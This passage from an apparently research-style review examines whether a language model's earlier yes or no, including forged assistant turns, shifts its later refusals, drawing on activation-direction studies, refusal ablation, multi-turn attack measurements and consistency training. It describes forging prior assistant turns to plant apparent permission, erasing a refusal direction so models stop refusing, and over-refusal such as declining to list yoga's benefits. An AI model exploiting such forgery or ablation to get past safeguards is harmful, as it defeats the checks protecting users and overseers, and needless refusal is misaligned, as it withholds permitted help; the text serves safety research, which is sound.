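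Wang and Koch did compare sources, and found that a planted moral rating had the most influence when the prompt attributed it to the model itself, though the effect was weaker in most newer models. There is therefore fairly good evidence that such labels matter, but in both studies the label was a claim in the user's message.

Telling a model that an answer is its own can also change how it rates the answer without changing what it does. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) compared how models treated identical answers attributed to themselves or to another assistant. Models rated the answers about 0.10 points more reliable on a seven-point scale when the prompt described them as their own, but were no less willing to correct errors in them. If the same is true of refusals, a model could rate its earlier agreement to a request slightly more favourably and still decide the next request as it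 otherwise would.

### The same answer as a turn and as a quotation

The most direct test of position is to move the same text from the assistant's turn into a quotation. Ni (2026) did this with factual questions in *Position Matters More Than Channel*. Qwen3.5-27B first answered multiple-choice questions with a few sentences of reasoning, and Ni then added a message saying that another participant had chosen a particular wrong option. The relevant results come from 100 questions that the model got right in only three to five of seven screening attempts.

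With no earlier answer in view, the model ended up wrong in 27.6% of the cases it had originally got right. When its own reasoning and answer appeared as its previous turn, this fell to 1.9%. Ni also put exactly the same text in the user's message and called it another participant's solution. The protection was nearly identical. Compared with having no earlier answer, and after allowing for errors that occurred without any advice, the earlier text reduced the effect of the wrong advice by these amounts:

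| Wrong advice | Earlier text as the model's own turn | Same text quoted from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Names an option only | 22.3 points | 22.2 points |
| Adds a persuasive false argument | 16.3 points | 15.8 points |

This evidence suggests that the model relied on the reasoning in front of it, regardless of who had supposedly written it. Seeing its earlier answer also made the model less likely to correct mistakes. When the model had first been wrong, a message naming the right option corrected 80.2% of the answers with no earlier turn in view, but only 23.3% when the model's own reasoning was there. The comparison with quoted text suggests that ownership of the reasoning contributed little to this resistance, even though it looks like human stubbornness about one's own opinion.

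Ni's data can't rule out a difference of about five points between the two versions. The format also differed, because the model's own turn was part of a three-message conversation, while the quotation was inside a single message. A worked solution, unlike a bare yes or no, contains arguments that can persuade on their merits. Ni tried shorter versions with only the chosen letter, but too many replies in the quoted condition were unfinished to draw a conclusion.

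A more specific reason not to generalise is that Qwen3.5-27B is one of the models in which Li and colleagues found no self-index. A model that does not mark assistant turns as its own would probably treat the two versions alike. The result could be different in Qwen3.8-27B, which has the same architecture and a strong index. Running Ni's experiment on it would be an easy and informative next step.

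### The missing test on refusals

No published study appears to have measured how refusal changes when an earlier acceptance or refusal is moved from the assistant's turn to a quoted third party. Yang and colleagues put all their forged acceptances and refusals in assistant turns. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* used refusals that the models had actually given, also in their own turns. *Written Once, Read Differently* traces a "commitment direction" inside models, but the earlier yes or no is always the assistant's.

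The missing experiment should vary position and attribution separately. It could use four presentations of the same earlier exchange:

| Position of the earlier reply | Attributed to this model | Attributed to another assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant turn | A system message says that this model wrote the earlier reply | A system message says that this model has taken over from another assistant |
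| Quotation in a user message | The user says that the exchange comes from an earlier chat with this model | The user says that it comes from a chat with a different assistant |

Each presentation would have an accepting and a refusing version, for eight conditions, and the direct request would be a ninth. In the quoted conditions, the assistant would answer the quotation with a single neutral word before the user makes the final request, so that every history has the same number of messages. The neutral word would follow both the accepting and the refusing quotation, so it should not by itself produce a gap between them.

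To rule out copying and repeated requests as explanations, the earlier exchange should concern a different request from the final one. In the April Fools' example, the assistant would accept or decline the request for a joke out-of-office reply, and the user would then ask for the resignation letter. The accepting and declining responses should be about equally long, and neither should state a general rule that also covers the letter.

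To avoid forging a reply, the researchers could ask the model for the out-of-office reply many times and keep one acceptance and one refusal. This works only for requests that the model sometimes accepts and sometimes declines, but self-perception theory also predicts the strongest effect for those requests. To test whether actual authorship matters, the researchers could also put another model's equally clear yes or no in the assistant's turn without telling the model.

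The result to look at is the difference between two precedent gaps:

ownership effect = gap when attributed to this model − gap when attributed to another assistant

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 24 points for a reply attributed to this model and 10 for the same reply attributed to another assistant. The ownership effect is then 14 points, and the other 10 do not depend on whose reply it is. Researchers should calculate this separately for assistant turns and quotations. If only position matters, the gap will be larger in the assistant's turn regardless of the attribution in the system message, which pattern continuation could explain. An ownership effect in both positions would be much better evidence for self-perception, although a learned habit of staying consistent with anything called "your" answer could still produce it.

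Such an experiment would have to be larger than most existing ones. An ownership effect is calculated from four compliance rates, and with n independent answers behind each rate, its standard error can be as high as 1/√n. At that standard error, the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect would require about 780 answers per condition. With 400 per condition, the number in Yang and colleagues' main comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 14 points or more. Comparing the conditions request by request would reduce both the number of answers needed and the smallest detectable effect, but the experiment would still need a broad set of requests rather than many repetitions of a few.

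The researchers should ask the model who wrote the earlier reply only in separate copies of each conversation, because the question could draw the model's attention to authorship. In open models with a self-index, they could also apply Li and colleagues' removal edit to the earlier reply without changing the transcript. If the precedent gap shrank while the model could still report whether it had agreed or declined in that reply, part of the reply's influence would depend on the model marking it as its own.

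## What happens inside a model when its earlier answer steers the next?

In open models, researchers can trace how an earlier answer affects the model's internal state as well as its replies. Marcus Armstrong's *Written Once, Read Differently* traces how a single word in an assistant turn, Yes or No, changes the answer to a different question, then removes most of the effect by editing the model's activations. The questions are about things like chess and tomatoes, so the experiment doesn't directly test refusal, but it shows what an earlier answer does inside a model more precisely than any behavioural test.

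### One word of difference

Armstrong chose 120 subjects from four groups (activities, foods, animals, and social groups such as lawyers and nurses) and wrote six yes/no questions for each group. In one example, the user asks whether chess is a sport, the assistant answers, and the user then asks whether chess is mainly a hobby. The assistant's first answer is forged as Yes in one version of the conversation and No in the other, and the two transcripts differ only in that token. Asking every pair of questions in both orders for each subject gives 3,600 pairs.

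The measure is the coupling, which is the change in the log-odds of answering Yes to the later question:

coupling = log-odds of Yes after an earlier Yes − log-odds of Yes after an earlier No

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model calls chess mainly a hobby 60% of the time after saying that it is a sport, and 75% of the time after denying it. The log-odds are 0.41 and 1.10, and the coupling is the first minus the second, or −0.69. A positive coupling means that a yes makes another yes more likely. The coupling is the precedent gap on a log-odds scale, with opinions in place of acceptances and refusals.

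The 22 models ranged from half a billion to about 73 billion parameters. Nineteen had chat training (instruction tuning), and three were base models. In 21 of them, the earlier answer changed the probability of Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, ignoring direction. In the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, the average was 71 points. When given the later question alone, the tuned models gave one answer a probability of at least 99% for about two thirds of the test pairs, so even a sizeable change in log-odds may not change the answer.

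In the main version, the system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. The earlier Yes was in the assistant's turn, but it was a fictional respondent's opinion, so an effect under this prompt doesn't show that a model draws conclusions about itself. In-context learning explains the effect well enough, since the answer is evidence about whoever is speaking in the transcript.

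### A direction for yes and no

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. A direction in the residual stream is a fixed pattern of change that raises some numbers and lowers others by set amounts. A single number measures how far a token's list lies along that pattern.

Armstrong found a commitment direction for each question by taking the list at the answer token when the answer is Yes and subtracting the list at the same token when the answer is No. The difference shows how the choice of answer changes the model's internal state.

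These traces predict the couplings. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two opposites. In every model, the higher the cosine similarity between two questions' directions, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with a rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.85 on subjects set aside for testing. The correlation was still 0.27 to 0.68 after controlling for the similarity of the questions and of the model's state before answering, so similar wording explains only part of it. Each direction came from a conversation that contained only its own question, so one could make a fair guess at how the sport answer will affect the hobby question without ever asking the two together.

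In the lowest layers, information about the earlier answer is present only at the answer token. In higher layers, attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry it to the later question. This starts about 15% to 30% of the way through the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, and later in the Qwen models.

### Removing one direction

The commitment directions of different questions have a large part in common. Armstrong averaged them into one shared direction per model and erased it with the formula

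h′ = h − ((h · u) − m) u

Here h is a token's list, u is the shared direction with its length set to 1, h · u is how far h lies along u, and m is the average of h · u in ordinary text. In a toy model with two numbers per token, the list might be (5, 2) after Yes and (1, 2) after No, so the direction runs along the first number. If m is 3, both lists become (3, 2), and later layers receive the same list whichever answer the assistant gave.

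The edit covered every token in the layers where the model passes the answer on. It left at most 15% of the coupling in each of the 22 models, and at most 17% in any tuned model when Armstrong grouped questions by how sure the model was. Removing a random direction from the tuned models left between 75% and 106% of the coupling. So the coupling depends on that one direction, and the drop isn't just a result of disturbing the model's activations.

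It is less clear whether the direction represents a commitment. The direction is the difference between a Yes and a No, and the edit also acts on the tokens of the later question, where the model is preparing its answer. In some models, the edit changed answers to questions that had no earlier answer before them. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to say yes or no. It might also carry a yes from the user or another assistant, in which case the name "self-commitment" would overstate what the direction represents.

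### When a yes makes the next yes less likely

A model that simply tried to keep agreeing with itself would have mostly positive couplings. The three base models did, but chat training lowered the share in all of their tuned versions:

| Base model | Positive couplings before tuning | Positive couplings after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 52% in Qwen3-4B, 12% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |

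In 15 of the 19 tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. Several were close to an even split, but in five, including Llama-3.1-8B, about 20% or fewer of the pairs were positive. In those five, an earlier yes usually counted against the next one.

An earlier answer leaves a similar trace in all these models, but their later layers use it differently. To measure the difference, Armstrong added a step of fixed size along the shared direction towards Yes and recorded how the later answer moved. It moved towards No for 0% to 21% of questions in the base models, for 14% to 49% in their direct chat versions, and for 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. How the later answer moved predicted a pair's coupling well in nearly all models, but the strength of the trace the earlier answer left along the direction hardly predicted it.

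Some negative couplings reflect consistent answers. The food questions ask whether something is a fruit, a vegetable or a nut, and someone who has called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. The share of positive couplings is therefore an imperfect measure of how consistent a model is. But pairs drawn from those three categories make up only 180 of the 3,600, or 5% (calculated here). A few other categories, such as sport and hobby, compete more loosely, while "honest" and "trustworthy" should be positively coupled. Competing categories can't explain a model in which nearly nine in ten couplings are negative.

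The effect of the system prompt is a bigger problem for that explanation, because whether a tomato can be both a fruit and a vegetable does not depend on who is answering. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that it was a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of positive couplings rose from 12% to 81%. The ten attention heads that had contributed most under the survey prompt now contributed in the opposite direction.

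One possibility is contrast, in which a judgement moves away from the one before it. For example, a lawyer who has just been called competent may seem less honest by comparison. Another possibility is that tuned models have learned to vary their answers, because a respondent who says yes to everything is hard to believe. The second explanation would fit the change of prompt, but both are guesses that the experiment didn't test.

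The reversal was also unusual. In the five other models that Armstrong tested under both prompts, the share changed by only 2 to 17 points. Under the assistant prompt, which is closer to the situation in which models refuse requests, positive couplings were a majority in three of the six models and a minority in the other three.

These results weaken the idea that models repeat themselves out of a general drive for consistency. A model can keep a clear record of its earlier yes, and that record can make the next yes less likely. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports behaviour that looks similar. Refusing a large request made Claude Opus 5 more willing to grant a smaller one and Gemini 3.1 Pro less willing. Nobody has examined the internals of those two models to find out why, and a survey answer may not affect later answers the way a refusal does.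 When Yang and colleagues forged two refusals of the same request, average compliance across their eight models fell.

### What the removal costs

Armstrong tested whether editing a model to remove the influence of its earlier answers also made it worse in other ways. The main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. When the edit covered every token, perplexity rose by less than 10% in 14 of the 19 tuned models. The table shows the other five.

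| Model | Rise in perplexity, every token edited | Rise in perplexity, first token spared | Single answers unchanged, first token spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,440% | 10% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 0.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 0.2% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 1.3% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 0.3% | 91% |

Gemma-2-27B also lost 23 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most of the damage came from editing the first token of the text, where many models direct a large share of their attention regardless of the text's content. Armstrong found that when the edit skipped this token, it did little damage in almost all cases and still removed nearly all of the coupling.

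The remaining problem is that the edit, which was meant to stop one answer from influencing another, also changed some answers to questions asked alone. The last column gives the share of these yes-or-no answers that stayed the same. Three of the 19 models kept fewer than 90% of them, and two of those three changed more than a third.

For this reason, Armstrong calls the edit an analysis tool and advises testing it on the intended task before deploying it. The study also didn't test tasks where the model should be consistent, such as following a plan it has already agreed on with a user.

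### Refusal has a direction of its own

The method used to find the commitment direction was already used to study refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) took 13 open chat models and compared each model's average activations on harmful instructions with its average activations on harmless ones. The difference gave one direction per model. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

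Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully account for refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that steering against one direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but did not eliminate them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. Safety refusals were closer to one another than to refusals in which the model lacked an ability or enough information.

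That grouping is relevant to the scope explanation, which holds that a refusal carries over only as far as its stated reason. If a model represents "I don't know enough" differently from "this is wrong", that difference could still be available when the user asks for something smaller. But the study compared separate kinds of refusal and did not examine what happens in the turn after one.

A model can also judge a request harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the model's states at two points just before the reply begins. The states at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

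To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes. Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer as no, even though the same push made the model refuse harmless requests.

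The angle between the two directions depends on the model and the layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, close to a right angle. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the directions in Llama-3.1-8B are fairly well aligned in the middle layers but much less so in the late ones. They also found that a model can fail to detect harm in a request and then detect it in its own reply while writing it.

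The separation between harm and refusal signals suggests two ways an earlier yes could weaken a refusal. Suppose the model has written the joke out-of-office reply and is now asked for the resignation letter. Its earlier agreement could make the letter seem less harmful, as if someone had already checked that the colleague wouldn't mind. Or the letter could seem just as harmful as before, but the model could be less inclined to refuse. Only the second is self-perception in the sense of this question, because the yes would be evidence about the model's willingness and not about the colleague. Compliance rates can't distinguish the two, but the harm and refusal signals could.

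### How the signals change over a conversation

A few studies have measured these signals across several turns, mostly in conversations designed to lead a model towards a harmful reply. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) examined three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. As the conversations went on, the harmful ones became easier to distinguish from benign ones by the model's internal state. This distinction was clearest when the model was given the whole history, but it was only weakly related to the signal that separated successful attacks from failed ones.

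So the models still seemed to detect the harm. This mildly favours the view that long conversations affect the decision to refuse. But Husieva and Alvarez point out that the later messages may be more explicit, which would make the harm easier to detect. Their measure of refusal is also indirect, and they did not test causation.

An earlier study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which Husieva and Alvarez summarise, found that one Llama model's internal state during its final reply looked increasingly like that of a benign reply as turns accumulated. The apparent conflict with Husieva and Alvarez's own result may arise because they measured the user's messages, while the earlier study measured the model's reply. A model's internal state could reflect the harm in a request when the model reads it and still be typical of ordinary helpfulness when the model answers. The earlier result also rests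 on only five conversations.

In a study of state-dependent safety failures, Li and colleagues found that one small model's refusal signal weakened as compliant replies accumulated, and that inserting refusals made later compliance less likely.

A harmless exchange has much less effect. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a safety method that relies on a refusal-related signal. The signal was active for 93.0% of harmful prompts on their own and for 89.5% after one benign question and answer on a related topic. A single extra turn is therefore not enough to switch the signal off.

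None of these internal measurements isolates the effect of the assistant's earlier answer. In the long conversations, the user's messages also changed, and there was no version of the benign exchange in which the assistant declined.

### Does the commitment direction affect refusals?

No experiment has yet linked the two. Armstrong used only opinions, not requests that a model might refuse. Yang and colleagues measured refusals after forged precedents, but only from the replies of hosted models, and they say their analysis does not establish the internal mechanism.

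The two directions also may not line up neatly, because "yes" can either agree to a request or confirm that the request is dangerous, and a model that has just said yes in the second sense will probably refuse. A direction that tracks willingness would separate these two uses, while one that mostly distinguishes Yes from No would treat them alike.

Researchers could test this directly on an open model. The user would ask for the out-of-office reply, and researchers would forge the assistant's turn as either a short acceptance or a short refusal. Subtracting the model's states at the end of these two turns would give a precedent direction, which researchers could compare with the commitment, harm and refusal directions. They could then erase the commitment direction from the earlier assistant turn alone and ask for the resignation letter. If this shrank the precedent gap and erasing a random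 direction did not, the commitment direction would be part of the cause.

Confining the edit to the earlier turn matters because erasing the direction everywhere, as in the main experiment on opinions, could change how readily the model says yes in general. The gap might then shrink only because the model had started to accept or refuse nearly everything. Comparing compliance rates for the direct request with and without the same edit to an unrelated earlier turn would help detect this.

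## Which parts of a conversation should a refusal depend on?

Even if researchers learned how to eliminate the precedent gap, it isn't obvious that they should. If a model's earlier refusals and the reasons for them had no effect on its later answers, users could more easily get it to comply by asking repeatedly. We need to decide which kinds of dependence on earlier turns are faults before working out how to train them away.

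### What the history can properly change

Suppose again that the user wants a mock resignation letter in a colleague's name. The table sorts what might appear earlier in the conversation.

| In the history | Example | Proper effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A fact from the user | The colleague is in on the joke | The letter becomes more acceptable |
| A stated purpose | The user plans to send the letter to the personnel department | It becomes less acceptable |
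| An aim spread over several requests | The user has asked how the colleague signs emails, who receives resignations, and how to send a message from a shared computer | It becomes much less acceptable |
| The content of an earlier answer | The joke out-of-office reply announces that the colleague has left for good, and the letter has to match it | The model should judge the two texts together |
| The bare fact of an earlier yes or no | The assistant agreed to write the joke reply, or declined | None |

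In the third row, each question is harmless alone, but together they suggest that someone wants the colleague out of a job. A model should become warier here, as may have happened in the staged cybersecurity dialogues. The evidence is in the user's questions, so it is the same whether the assistant answered or declined them.

The assistant's earlier answers matter too, but they can be a reason to refuse rather than a precedent for helping. If it has already answered all three questions, the letter is the only thing the user still needs, and writing it could do more harm than if the user had none of the answers. What matters is the information the user now has, so the case for refusing would be just as strong if the user had found it on a website.

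The same test applies to the reasons an assistant gives for refusing. An assistant might decline to write a letter on company paper because it could pass for a real one. The model should consider that risk in its next reply, because the risk exists no matter who pointed it out. But it shouldn't treat an earlier statement like "I don't write in real people's names" as a reason to refuse again, because if it has that rule it will apply it without a reminder, and if it doesn't, the statement was a mistake.

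### Reasons to stand by an earlier answer

People expect an assistant to be consistent, and a user has a fair complaint if it agrees to a request and then refuses the same request five minutes later. A model that ignored its past answers could seem erratic in this way. If it complies with a borderline request 70% of the time and decides independently each time, two answers to the same request will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

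Randomness also helps users who keep asking. If the model complies with a riskier request 10% of the time, a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one yes (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Repeating a question should not overturn a reasoned refusal, and a model that gave weight to its first refusal would be less likely to give in.

But a user can get the same 65% by opening ten new conversations, each with no earlier refusal in the context. Precedent only stops people who stay in one conversation. Making the decision less random would help in both cases. If the model complied with the borderline request 98% of the time instead of 70%, two independent answers would differ only about 4% of the time.

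A better argument for giving weight to an earlier refusal is that the model may have noticed something relevant. Suppose it works out, while thinking before its reply, that the date on the letter is the day the colleague's contract comes up for renewal, and it declines without explaining why. Some software removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the refusal may be the only trace of that discovery in the transcript. A model that gave the refusal no weight would have to work out the connection again, and it might fail. The model could avoid most of this risk by stating the reason in its visible reply, where it would count as content.

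Some users have also relied on the model's earlier agreement. A model that agrees to move a company's files to a new server and then stops halfway can leave both servers unusable. Here too, the model can weigh the damage from stopping without treating its agreement as binding, because it would have the same reason to finish if another model had started the job.

That leaves true ties, where complying and refusing are equally good and the user wants the model to pick one. Letting the first answer decide would do little harm if the model could tell a tie from a mistake. But a model that has misjudged a request will often classify it as borderline, so a rule meant for ties would also lead the model to repeat its mistakes.

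### When the earlier answer was wrong or forged

Suppose a user asks for a joke out-of-office reply that mentions a colleague's medical leave, and the model writes it without considering that the leave is private. The user then asks for the colleague's resignation letter, with the illness given as the reason. If the model treats having written the reply as a reason to write the letter, its first mistake leads to a more harmful one. Judging the letter on its own gives the model another chance to notice the privacy problem.

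The harm from a mistaken refusal is harder to notice. Suppose a trainer in a personnel department asks for a sample resignation letter from an invented employee, and the assistant declines because it takes the name for a real person's. The trainer explains that the employee is invented, then asks for a sample reference letter as well. If the earlier refusal still affects the assistant's answer, the trainer may get a vaguer letter than someone who opened the conversation with that request. Answers in the cybersecurity experiment were also sometimes vaguer after forged refusals, and users may never learn that they could have had a fuller answer.

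Forgery makes this worse, because anyone who can write the model's earlier turns can make it appear to have already given permission. Batitskaia (2026), in *A model remembers nothing*, notes that a model has no memory of past turns to check a planted reply against. Some models recognise planted turns anyway, but none does so reliably. Developers also have ordinary reasons to shorten or correct old replies, so an edited history is not a sign of bad intent. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the guidance flags an API change for edited histories.

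If a model gave no weight to having agreed to a request earlier, forging that agreement would gain nothing. But a forger could still insert a turn in which the assistant reports that the colleague has approved the joke. So when nothing else in the transcript supports a factual claim in the model's past turns, the model should trust it about as much as an unverified claim from the user.

### What developers have published

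OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, published on 29 October 2026, replaced one from August. Much of the document concerns whose instructions prevail. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order of authority since September 2025 has been Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline, where Root covers the rules that nobody can override in a conversation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the October version with its predecessor and finds this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

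The order has no level for the assistant's own messages. It seems to follow that an earlier yes is not an instruction, and that a user can't invoke it as permission. The wording on refusals points the same way. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey users and developers "except when they fall into specific categories that require refusal or safe completion", where "they" means the instructions. What matters on this wording is the kind of instruction, not how the assistant answered the last one. (A safe completion gives as much help as the model safely can, instead of a flat no.)

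The October 2026 version of the Model Spec adds a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This treats the history as evidence about the user, which is the legitimate way for a refusal to depend on it. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting to context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request. A model that became generally reluctant after one refusal would arguably be overgeneralising.

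The Model Spec describes aims, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI acknowledging that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's rules of action because it emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic wants Claude to judge requests that might cause harm by weighing their benefits and drawbacks. An earlier yes is not in itself a benefit or drawback of writing the letter, so it has no obvious role in that judgement. Anthropic also wants Claude's values to stay stable under persistent pressure.

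The second is harder to apply. Resisting pressure means not giving in because a user has asked five times, but this gives no guidance when nobody is pressing and two conversations differ only in the model's own earlier answer. Either standing by that answer or correcting it could show stable values. OpenAI's order of authority doesn't settle this either, because it ranks instructions, and a model could follow the ranking perfectly while its past answers still made it more or less willing to comply.

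### The same refusal, word for word

An assistant can keep refusing a request and still change its reply to address what the user says. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called refusal looping, in which an assistant repeats a refusal without responding to anything the user has said since. In the paper's example, the user argues first that a shop has insurance and then that nobody is getting hurt. The assistant answers both times that it cannot encourage illegal behaviour.

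The example comes from 2,980 simulated dialogues. Deng and colleagues had a language model play users with 298 different personas, most of them facing an ethical problem, in conversations with five chat models, including GPT-4o and two from the Llama family. In half the dialogues, the simulated user also followed an emotional script that moved from mild confusion through blame and a direct challenge to fatigue. With the script, the share of dialogues containing at least one breakdown of any kind rose from 64% to 77% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 91% for Llama-3-8B. Another model labelled the breakdowns, and human coders judged 92% of a sample of 100 labels appropriate.

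Deng and colleagues conclude that verbatim refusals lead to an "interactional dead end", where the user escalates or leaves while the chatbot keeps repeating itself. That is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because the simulated users followed a script in which they escalated and then disengaged whatever the assistant wrote. Real people might give up sooner or accept the second refusal. Repetition also varied by model. On a measure of how much a model's replies within one dialogue overlap, where 1 would mean identical replies, an emotional-support version of Llama scored 0.31 and GPT-4o scored 0.04. Word-for-word repetition may therefore be rare in current models, which are much stronger than these.

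The dialogues also contained the opposite failure. One assistant told the user that the matter was "not a huge deal", then two turns later demanded that the user take full responsibility. Deng and colleagues propose "normative stability", meaning ethical boundaries that stay clear across turns but still respond to context. They suggest, among other things, penalising changes of stance in evaluations. This would need care, because the assistant's second position was arguably better than its first, and a simple penalty would have encouraged it to keep the first. The two replies would have agreed without a penalty if the assistant had based both on the same judgement of the same facts.

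For refusals, they recommend acknowledging the user's point of view and offering a constructive next step. A model can do this without reconsidering its decision every time. If the user asks for the letter again, the model could mention that it has already declined, answer the user's new argument and suggest a card that everyone signs. Every part of that reply depends on the conversation history, which is not a fault.

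### A precise target

The target has two conditions. Let u be everything that the user, the developer and any tools have contributed to the conversation. Let f be the content of the assistant's earlier turns, such as facts, reasons and drafts, and let d record which earlier requests it accepted and which it refused. For a new request q and each possible decision a (refusal, bounded assistance or full compliance), the first condition is

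P(a | u, f, d, q) = P(a | u, f, d′, q)

for any two records d and d′. The precedent gap is then zero for every request, and the model also doesn't move from full to bounded help because of an earlier no. The condition concerns probabilities, so two individual replies can still differ by chance. It covers the decision and leaves the wording free.

A model that refused everything or agreed to everything would meet this condition. The second condition is therefore that the decision must still respond to u, f and q wherever they affect the harm or the value of helping. This rules out hiding the history from the model, which would close the gap but also hide the grudge, the stated purpose and the three suspicious questions.

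The first condition applies only when the new request means the same in both histories. "Now make it shorter", for example, doesn't qualify, because after a refusal there is no text to shorten.

Suppose the content of the joke out-of-office reply is irrelevant to the resignation letter. If the model writes the letter in 70 of 100 attempts after agreeing to write the reply, it should also write the letter in about 70 of 100 attempts after declining to write the reply. If the user has mentioned wanting the colleague fired, both numbers should fall to nearly zero.

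## What training could make refusals independent of the model's past answers?

No published study appears to have trained a model specifically so that agreeing to or refusing earlier requests has no effect on its next decision. But researchers have trained models to ignore other irrelevant parts of a prompt, to recover from a harmful start, and to resist harmful requests spread over several messages. In the closest work, one team trained a model to rely less on its own earlier replies in mathematics.

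### Where the dependence may come from

The people in a language model's training text mostly behave consistently. In a dialogue written to train a chat model, the assistant usually follows one set of guidelines throughout. If it accepted the first borderline request, it probably accepts the second too, so training on such dialogues can teach a model to let its earlier answers influence later ones. Safety training does little to weaken this tendency because it mostly uses single requests.

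Evidence supports only parts of this account. Lyu, Cai and colleagues studied a similar tendency within a single reply in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026). They measured the probability two base models assigned to each successive token in refusals and harmful answers to the same requests. In both kinds of reply, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and stayed high. So once a reply has begun as a refusal, even a model without safety training tends to continue it as one.

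Lyu and colleagues argue that ordinary refusal training is shallow because it raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.05 for the first word of a refusal and 0.98 for a later word. The increases are then proportional to 0.95 and 0.02, so the model learns almost entirely at the start. Their proof assumes that later tokens are nearly certain, which their measurements support only loosely. They note that probabilities around 0.5 are already high for ordinary prose, but at 0.5 the increase would still be about half as large as at the first word.

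It is conjecture that the argument about tokens in a reply extends to turns in a conversation, and one result complicates it. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, base models already tended to follow one yes with another, and chat training weakened or reversed this tendency. If refusals work the same way, the dependence comes more from ordinary text than from dialogues with a consistent assistant. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a base model on the same requests. One copy would train on dialogues with a single assistant, and the other on dialogues that mix replies from a strict and a lenient assistant, so that earlier answers don't predict later ones. If consistent dialogues create the dependence, the first copy should have the larger precedent gap.

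Some methods explicitly favor consistency with past answers. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a check in which a judge model lists any of a speaker's earlier lines that conflict with the latest one. This check makes sense for a simulated person, but if a developer rewarded a chat model for passing it, the model would lose points for refusing a request it had earlier agreed to by mistake.

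### The same answer with and without a distraction

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains something irrelevant. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contained only the request, and the wrapped prompt added irrelevant text, such as the user's guess at the answer. The model answered the clean prompts, and the researchers then fine-tuned it to give the same answers to the wrapped ones. Because the answers come from the current model, a developer that changes its rules does not have to rewrite an old set of examples.

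For refusals, the wrapped prompts were disguised harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. On one test set, training reduced the share of disguised requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash fulfilled from 67.8% to 2.9%.

The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A second version of the method matches the model's activations on the two prompts instead of its words. The table shows each version's results on Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

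| What the training matches | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the reply | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |

The harmless sets contain only 191 prompts in all, so the second column is imprecise. Irpan and colleagues also left out the examples developers normally add to teach a model to answer such harmless requests, and they expect adding them would help.

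In this method the target replies are fixed before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model learn from its own current replies. They start with two copies of one model. The student, which they train, answers the wrapped prompt. The teacher, which stays frozen, sees the clean prompt and scores every token that the student wrote:

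δ = log P(token | wrapped prompt, reply so far) under the student − log P(token | clean prompt, reply so far) under the teacher

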